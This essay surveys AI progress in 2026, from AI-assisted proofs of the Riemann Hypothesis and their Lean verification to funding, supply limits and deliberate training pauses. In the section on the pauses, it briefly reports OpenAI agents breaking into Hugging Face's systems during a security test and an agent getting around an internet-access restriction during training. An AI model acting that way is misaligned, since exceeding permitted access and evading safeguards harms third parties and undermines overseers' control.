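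OpenAI's model solved a problem that others had posed, but outsiders can't yet tell how much of its method was new. Lean can verify that a proof is correct, but it can't show where the ideas came from. OpenAI learned from the rumour alone that current models could probably solve at least one Millennium problem, which is useful to know before spending millions of dollars.

### The 722 manuscripts

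In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts of AI-made mathematics at once. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results and says mathematicians now call the event "The Drop". Alpöge, who worked for a competitor, called it the most significant moment in mathematical history.

The number of results is weak evidence of their novelty. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* warns that AI could produce hundreds of thousands of variations on a theorem that add almost nothing to mathematical knowledge. Checking a proof is also far easier than understanding it. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the formal proofs in the release and confirming that they were internally consistent, without understanding any of them.

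At least one result was clearly important. Two of the manuscripts dealt with the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann Hypothesis that had also been unproven. A later paper on the same subject, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), states that its author had the idea, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof, and the author improved it.

### The Riemann Hypothesis and Stepanov's method

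The Riemann zeta function starts from the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s and so on, where s is a complex number, with a real and an imaginary part. The sum has a finite value only if the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to almost every other s. It is zero at −2, −4 and the other negative even numbers. All its other zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that their real parts are all 1/2.

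The position of the Riemann zeta function's zeros limits how much the number of primes can differ from a simple estimate. There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes up to 10^24. Ignoring slowly growing factors, the estimate's error is at most about 10^12 if the Riemann hypothesis is true. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts ruled out only zeros with real parts above 7/8, which would allow an error of about 10^21.

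On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis, along with a generalised version that gives similar information about, for example, primes ending in 7. In the announcement, he calls the argument a descendant of Stepanov's.

Stepanov's method bounds the number of solutions to equations such as y² = x³ + x + 1 in arithmetic modulo a prime p, where only the remainder after division by p matters. Such an equation has about p solutions, and the counterpart of the Riemann Hypothesis is that this number differs from p by at most a constant times the square root of p. Stepanov constructed a polynomial for which every solution is a zero repeated m times, just as 2 is a zero of (x − 2)^3 repeated three times. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so there are at most D/m solutions.

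Without the constants, this gives a bound of roughly p + m + p/m. If p is about 10,000, the excess over p is 1,010 when m is 10 or 1,000, but only 200 when m is 100, the square root of p.

Stepanov's method uses derivatives to measure a polynomial's multiplicity at a point, meaning how many times over it is zero there. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method had no obvious counterpart for ordinary primes. Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, each of which imitates one unit of multiplicity. Automorphic forms are functions with a great many symmetries, and a theta lift turns an automorphic form for one group of symmetries into one for another group. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, though he added that the length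 could hardly be anything else. It matches the best value of the multiplicity m in Stepanov's method.

Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a Czech news report, explains that a central idea is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. For comparison, a whole number smaller than 2^100 but divisible by it can only be 0. Stepanov's polynomial is limited in a similar way, because it can't have more zeros than its degree allows.

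*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, explains the rest of the argument. The chains lead to an upper limit on a certain weighted sum over the primes. This limit is only slightly larger than √x and holds throughout long ranges of x. A zero with real part 0.7 would make the sum swing by about x^0.7, which would eventually exceed the limit. The same reasoning rules out any real part greater than 1/2. Real parts below 1/2 are ruled out too, because zeros are symmetric about 1/2, so a zero with real part 0.3 would require another with real part 0.7.

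### What Alpöge contributed

Alpöge had prepared for the problem since he was a student. He writes that he planned to combine two ideas from a simpler "toy" setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then moved ahead of him with what he describes as tens of astonishing steps. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he acknowledged having a limited grasp of some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms.

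Hindustan Times points out that Alpöge has published neither his prompts nor the amount of compute he used, so outsiders have to take his word for how he and Claude divided the work. His employer had gone public the day before the announcement and benefits if Claude is credited with the most impressive part. But Alpöge also had a personal reason to claim more of the credit himself, because he had dreamed of solving the problem since his youth.

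AI from OpenAI seems to have contributed too. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the timeline in Alpöge's letter starts with OpenAI's announcement of a "Stepanov determinant" on 6 October and ends with the generalised hypothesis on 16 November, less than six weeks later.

### Checking and shortening the proof

Alpöge released the proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean in about 175,000 files. The next day, the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics, and the organisation that develops Lean certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers. Two of these have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo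 ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the whole proof compiled and that its main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A physics student's claim to have found a fatal flaw spread widely online, but Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale* (2026) reports that the experts' verdict has held up.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version with only 76,000 lines, 0.4 per cent of the original. Claude wrote all the code. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, a Chinese report, describes how they did it. Outsiders had already deleted code that the final theorems never use, but that removed only about 8 per cent. Sernau instead expanded the definitions until the proof became one long, flat argument, simplified it across the old file boundaries, and reorganised it. Some parts needed new arguments.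 The original took 21 hours to compile on powerful rented hardware, while the short version compiles in one or two hours on an ordinary machine.

Rubinstein found that six checkers accepted the short version and that it proves the same five theorems, so most of the original length was unnecessary. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge himself wrote that the code was "full of garbage". He also explained that his claim of a 250,000-page written proof had been a joke.

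The certificates leave almost no doubt that the hypothesis is true, but by early December nobody had published a complete proof that people had read and checked. Rubinstein's 265-page guide derives the hypothesis from thirteen numbered statements but does not prove any of them outright. Root.cz describes two fuller accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, that relied heavily on AI and had not received a full independent review. On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation from a bound on a sum over primes, but did not prove the bound. A mathematician could therefore study the outline and check some parts in detail, but still had to rely on Lean for the rest.

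The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, news also broke of a separate proof attempt that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself says the 940-page manuscript still has problems and is far from ready.

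### How new the proof is

In March 2026, before any of this, Tao said in an interview that mathematicians value problems like the Riemann Hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If that expectation was right, the proof must contain one or the other. Rubinstein's outline points to a new connection, since it links the distribution of primes to elliptic curves and theta functions in a way that surprised people.

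The best sign of a new method is that it works on other problems. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had extended the argument to a broader family of zeta functions. Its proof compiles but assumes three outside results, and nobody has fully confirmed that the proof states them correctly. Alpöge and Claude had already proved the generalised Riemann Hypothesis, a large extension of the original, but they proved the two together.

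| Result | Kind of achievement | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 728 | Open problem solved with known methods | Similar results existed |
| Unit distance and Jacobian conjectures | Open problems solved | Each answer is a counterexample to one claim |
| Two thirds of the zeros | Known line of work extended | People supplied many of the ideas |
| Forced Navier–Stokes | Open problem solved | The origin of the ideas is in dispute |
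| The 722 manuscripts | Mostly open problems | Few people have studied them closely |
| Riemann Hypothesis | Open problem solved, probably by a new method | Nobody yet understands the whole proof |

None of these results is yet a new theory in the strict sense. Theta lifts and automorphic forms are human concepts, and mathematicians had already posed the hypothesis and worked out many of its consequences. A new theory may still emerge once people have digested the proof. McBurnett reports that, before the proof appeared, Tao argued for giving more credit to the work of digesting proofs, which he called finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof". If Claude or another model did that work, that would be closer to creating a theory than producing the original proof was.

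Mathematicians disagree about how much the result matters. Martin Bridson, the president of the Clay Institute, called the announcement historic. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), James Maynard, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, was excited to see the problem solved but found it slightly unsatisfying that AI had done it. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the proof to Move 37, a move by the program AlphaGo that surprised experts during its 2016 win over the Go champion Lee Sedol. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and leading advocate of Lean, said that mathematicians didn't yet know why the theorem was true.

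Others deny that the result is mathematics at all. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that the mathematician Eugenia Cheng compared the result to flying to the top of Everest by helicopter, which is a fine achievement in helicopter technology but isn't mountaineering.

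These objections may be right about the purpose of mathematics, but they are weak evidence about the limits of models. If Rubinstein completed his guide next year, De Toffoli and Duede's objection would lose most of its force, even though Claude's contribution would be the same as it was in November. In Cheng's analogy, too, the helicopter reaches the summit. A model did help establish a theorem that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove.

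Models have therefore produced something new in mathematics. They have probably also supplied a decisive new idea, though this depends on Alpöge's account of the work. Critics can still argue that models have not produced a new framework of concepts, and Wolf can do so without changing his standard, since he said in advance that elegant proofs would not count.

### Sciences without a proof checker

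Theories in biology or physics have to be tested by experiment, not by running a program overnight. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 explanations for a disease, and each takes three months to test. A laboratory that can run ten tests at a time would need 25 years to test them all. A method that relies on many attempts and quick checks works far less well when testing is this slow. Kimuya and colleagues have a point here, because a model can't work out from text alone what an instrument would have measured, although it could learn from real experimental results.

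The most prominent claim of 2026 in biology is in dispute. In September, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to *The New York Times*, a group in Copenhagen replied that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have repeated or developed what the researchers had told it. Like the Navier–Stokes dispute, this one is about where the ideas came from. An experiment can't settle that, but the complete record of the group's conversations with Claude could show which ideas the researchers had supplied.

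In a case reported in 2025, Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, took two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had reached the same conclusion after years of work but had not published it. Their experiments confirmed the hypothesis. However, the system could draw on an earlier paper from the group that already contained an important part of the answer. It still had to put the pieces together, so its hypothesis was a useful recombination of known findings.

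The best-known example in physics comes from February 2026. Physicists had calculated by hand how groups of up to six particles called gluons interact. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified their long formulas and guessed a general one for any number of gluons, which an internal OpenAI model then proved. The formula is a new result within an existing theory, and the physicists could check it by calculation, much as in mathematics. Specialists have yet to accept a theory of nature whose central concepts came from a model.

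## Money, supply and deliberate pauses as causes of a halt

AI progress could stop even if every method behind it still worked. A larger training run needs money, chips and electricity, and a developer has to decide to start it. In 2026 investors began to question the spending, data centres fell behind schedule, and OpenAI and Anthropic chose to hold back training.

### Spending and revenue

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta build many of the data centres that AI companies rent. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that together they invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They plan to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year. By comparison, OpenAI expects about $35 billion in revenue this year, and Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months.

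This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the four companies also use their data centres for their own products and rent them to many other customers. Growth in cloud revenue is a better guide. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that quarterly revenue rose by 103 per cent to $30.7 billion at Google Cloud and by 39 per cent to $46 billion at Amazon Web Services. Microsoft's Azure grew by 48 per cent to $33.2 billion. Together, the three businesses took in about $39 billion more than in the same quarter a year earlier, or $157 billion annualised.

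If equipment lasts five years, it has to earn back a fifth of its price each year. For $730 billion of investment, that is $146 billion a year, before the cost of electricity, staff and interest. Cloud revenue growth is about that large, but it isn't profit and doesn't all come from AI. The investment doesn't yet pay for itself, although a few more years of similar growth could change that.

The AI100 panel wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way". According to Constantin, the panel found that investment had surpassed that of earlier booms, but AI's economic effect did not show up in macroeconomic data or companies' returns.

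The cloud companies can no longer pay for the expansion out of their own earnings. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the *Financial Times*, reports that the combined free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) of Google, Meta and Amazon fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later. Of the four companies it covers, only Microsoft still had positive free cash flow. Their market value fell by about $900 billion after they published their results. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) adds that the advertising and retail businesses that fund the spending are growing more slowly, in Google's case partly because AI answers make its search engine less profitable.

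Companies are covering the difference with new shares and debt. AI-related borrowing passed $500 billion in 2026, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026). The large cloud companies borrowed $279 billion of this, more than two and a half times their total for all of 2025. They will probably need more, since Bank of America estimates that their investment could reach $1,163 billion in 2027 and leave them $163 billion short, as reported in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

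### The finances of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI is on course to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to a report by The Information cited in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). It has had trouble raising money. Xataka's *OpenAI va camino de gastar 45.000 millones de dólares este año* (2026) reports that it first sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then lowered the target to about $20 billion at $1.25 trillion.

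OpenAI is not close to running out of money. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026) puts its reserves at more than $100 billion at the end of September. At the expected rate, nearly half would remain at the end of 2027. The plan relies on revenue tripling to $105 billion in 2027, and if that fails, the reserves will shrink much faster.

Anthropic is in a stronger position. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times that of the same period in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO* reports that it earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter. It had an operating loss of $567 million, but only because of a $2 billion non-cash charge. Its IPO in November raised more than $100 billion. Investors have therefore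 become choosier, but they will still finance AI on an enormous scale.

Anthropic's risk comes from its purchase commitments. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) puts these at $895 billion, almost all for computing and nearly seven times the company's cash and short-term investments at the end of September. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, roughly what Anthropic would take in over a year at its third-quarter rate. It can make those payments, but making the later ones depends on sales continuing to grow, and growth slowed from more than 100 per cent in the second quarter to 45 per cent in the third.

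### How a funding shock would slow progress

A funding shock would probably start with investors and lenders. Lenders demand extra interest for the risk of lending to CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, and that premium rose by 5.57 percentage points in three months. On $10 billion of new debt, the increase adds $557 million a year in interest. A company in this position orders fewer chips, so AI developers have less new computing power to rent. The effect would take time to reach developers that reserve capacity in advance. Anthropic, for example, books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

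Chips that are already installed keep working, so lower spending does not mean less compute. Suppose the industry's stock of computing power has just grown from 100 to 250 units in a year, no chips wear out, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year as the year before. The stock would then grow as follows:

| Yearly spending on chips | Growth in the next year | Growth in the year after |
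|---|---|---|
| Rises about 1.8-fold each year | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Stays the same | 1.84-fold | 1.64-fold |
| Halves and stays there | 1.42-fold | 1.41-fold |

Just to keep up its old rate of growth, the industry has to spend almost 80 per cent more every year. If spending halves, a tenfold increase in compute would take more than six and a half years instead of two and a half. Progress would slow severely, but compute would still grow, and better methods could make up for some of the lost growth.

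Research could suffer more than these figures show. Anthropic spent only 27 per cent of its computing budget in the first half of 2026 on serving paying customers, and most of the rest on training, research and free users. If the budget stopped growing and paid use doubled, the share left for everything else would fall from 73 to 46 per cent. A company short of money has good reason to put paying customers first, because serving them brings in revenue immediately, unlike a training run.

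### Limits on supply

Sometimes a company has the money but can't get enough data-centre capacity. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 investment plan by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity. Google says demand for its data centres exceeds what it can supply. Anthropic's customers used more capacity than it had planned for, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at prices well above those in its long-term contracts.

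These shortages last for different lengths of time, and a shortage of power can take the longest to fix. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power projects completed in 2023 had typically requested a grid connection nearly five years earlier. Data-centre builders can shorten the wait by generating electricity on site, usually from gas, if they can get the turbines. New memory-chip factories take about as long as grid power. Micron, one of the main suppliers, began building one in Idaho in 2023 and planned to start production there in 2027.

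Approval for data centres is harder to predict because it depends on politics. In November 2026, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. A builder can apply in another town or country, so each rejection may only cause a delay, but finding a site gets harder as more places refuse.

All three limits restrict how fast capacity can grow, but they don't shut down existing data centres. Like a funding shock, they would cause a slowdown before a plateau. This is consistent with METR's finding that no serious bottleneck would stop Anthropic within 12 months, though that was the finding METR was least confident in.

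### The pauses of 2026

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test. OpenAI later paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra*, held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, an agent got around a restriction on internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then announced a wider pause in the training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks in the summer.

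OpenAI's pauses did not end its progress. By early December, Mowshowitz was calling GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, and its pretraining loss was well below that of the models from the start of the year. Some of Astra's training may have happened before the pauses, so this doesn't show how much time OpenAI lost to them.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company wanted time to protect its models against theft and make them behave more reliably, and that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to this work. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, smaller research projects are continuing, and the company will extend the delay if it isn't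 satisfied with its safety work by January.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a stronger new model to help develop the next one, and Amodei has proposed an initial legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. If a company produces a new generation every six months and all work on the next one stops during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 8 per cent and a 90-day wait by about half. In practice other work would continue, so the delay would be shorter.

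### A common limit based on loss

OpenAI wants developers to agree on when to stop. In the article that disclosed OpenAI's losses, Pachocki proposed a first limit, based on pretraining loss and other measures, that no developer would cross until the industry had reached a specific safety milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the programs that now monitor a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour. He gave no figure for the limit.

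Companies use different training data and tokenizers, so they would first need a common way to measure loss. Pachocki also acknowledges that a limit on loss alone would miss gains from longer reasoning, like those of o3. If developers stopped at a loss of 0.70, for example, and shifted their effort to post-training, the loss curve would be flat while capability continued to rise.

Rivals may not agree to a limit. Hindustan Times doubts whether either Anthropic, which now has public shareholders, or developers who release their models' weights would accept one. Amodei says that leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. A company that stopped alone for a year could lose its lead.

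Customers would have less to lose from a pause. The National argues that most businesses are far from making full use of existing models, citing an estimate that generative AI accounted for only 5.7 per cent of working hours by August 2025. A pause could improve AI companies' finances by reducing research spending, though it might make investors less willing to fund new data centres.

### Telling the causes apart

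A halt counts as a technical plateau only if developers keep trying, so a chosen pause is no evidence of one, and neither is a run that a company cancels for lack of money or chips. Outsiders can look for several signs:

| Cause of the halt | Price of computing power | Large training runs | Gain from each larger run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding shock | Falls | Companies cancel them | Unchanged |
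| Shortage of supply | Rises | Companies postpone them | Unchanged |
| Chosen pause | Changes little | Companies postpone them although they have the chips | Unchanged |
| Technical plateau | Falls later, as demand weakens | Companies complete them | Close to zero |

How much a larger training run improves a model is the most informative sign and the hardest for outsiders to see, as the dispute over Claude 3.5 Opus showed. A company with a poor result would also rather talk about safety than failure. Anthropic's stated reason for its current delay is easier to believe because the company announced the postponement before the run began, when it had no final result to hide. Disappointing small experiments could still have influenced the decision, and independent evaluators with access to the company's records could check that.

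Competitors' progress can help show why one company has stalled. If the methods had stopped working, other companies would get stuck at about the same level, but if one company had merely paused, the others could catch up. This test fails if the same limit affects every company, since they would all stop together. Observers would then have to rely on small training runs, or wait for the limit to end and see whether the gains resumed.

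In late 2026, short-term computing power was expensive and OpenAI's loss was falling faster than before. Both facts fit a supply shortage combined with voluntary delays much better than they fit a technical plateau.

### Forecasts and their record

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published four scenarios for AI up to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues at its present rate or accelerates. It considers all four plausible. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, progress could level off by 2030, for example because of a shortage of data or energy, but it could also continue or speed up dramatically. These lists of possibilities are useful, but they don't show planners how likely a stall is.

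In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The panel's superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, expected it in 2047. These dates are late enough to allow for a long stall, but they don't predict one. The institute says its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress. Within three weeks, actual results had nearly passed the panel's forecast for METR's time horizon at the end of 2026.

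Forecasts for the Riemann Hypothesis were even further off. In November 2025, a small group on the forecasting site Metaculus expected a solution in December 2059. According to Mowshowitz, the site's forecast was in the 2040s by July 2026 and stood at 2035 just before Alpöge announced the proof. Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters don't update their numbers regularly, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still well after 2026.

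The forecast moved earlier by more than 20 years in the 12 months before the proof, which is harder to attribute to bad luck than a single surprise. Good forecasters should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier, so a long series of revisions in the same direction suggests that they were reacting too slowly. After the proof, some people overreacted. On prediction markets, the estimated chance that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5 to more than 50 per cent within a week.

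Forecasts of AI progress have also been too early. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still need them. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. The figure at his own company was just over 80 per cent in May 2026 and passed 90 per cent by September, about a year late. Predictions of shortages have also been wrong, including the first estimate that high-quality training text would run out before 2026.

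None of these forecasts was about a funding shock, which may be harder to predict than a proof. Even OpenAI has had difficulty forecasting its own spending. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026) shows that in early 2025 the company expected to burn about $8 billion in 2026. It raised this to $17 billion later that year and to $25 billion in early 2026, and the latest figure is $45 billion. Its revenue forecasts were also too low, but by much less. Predicting the year the money will run out requires forecasting spending, revenue and how long investors will keep covering the difference.
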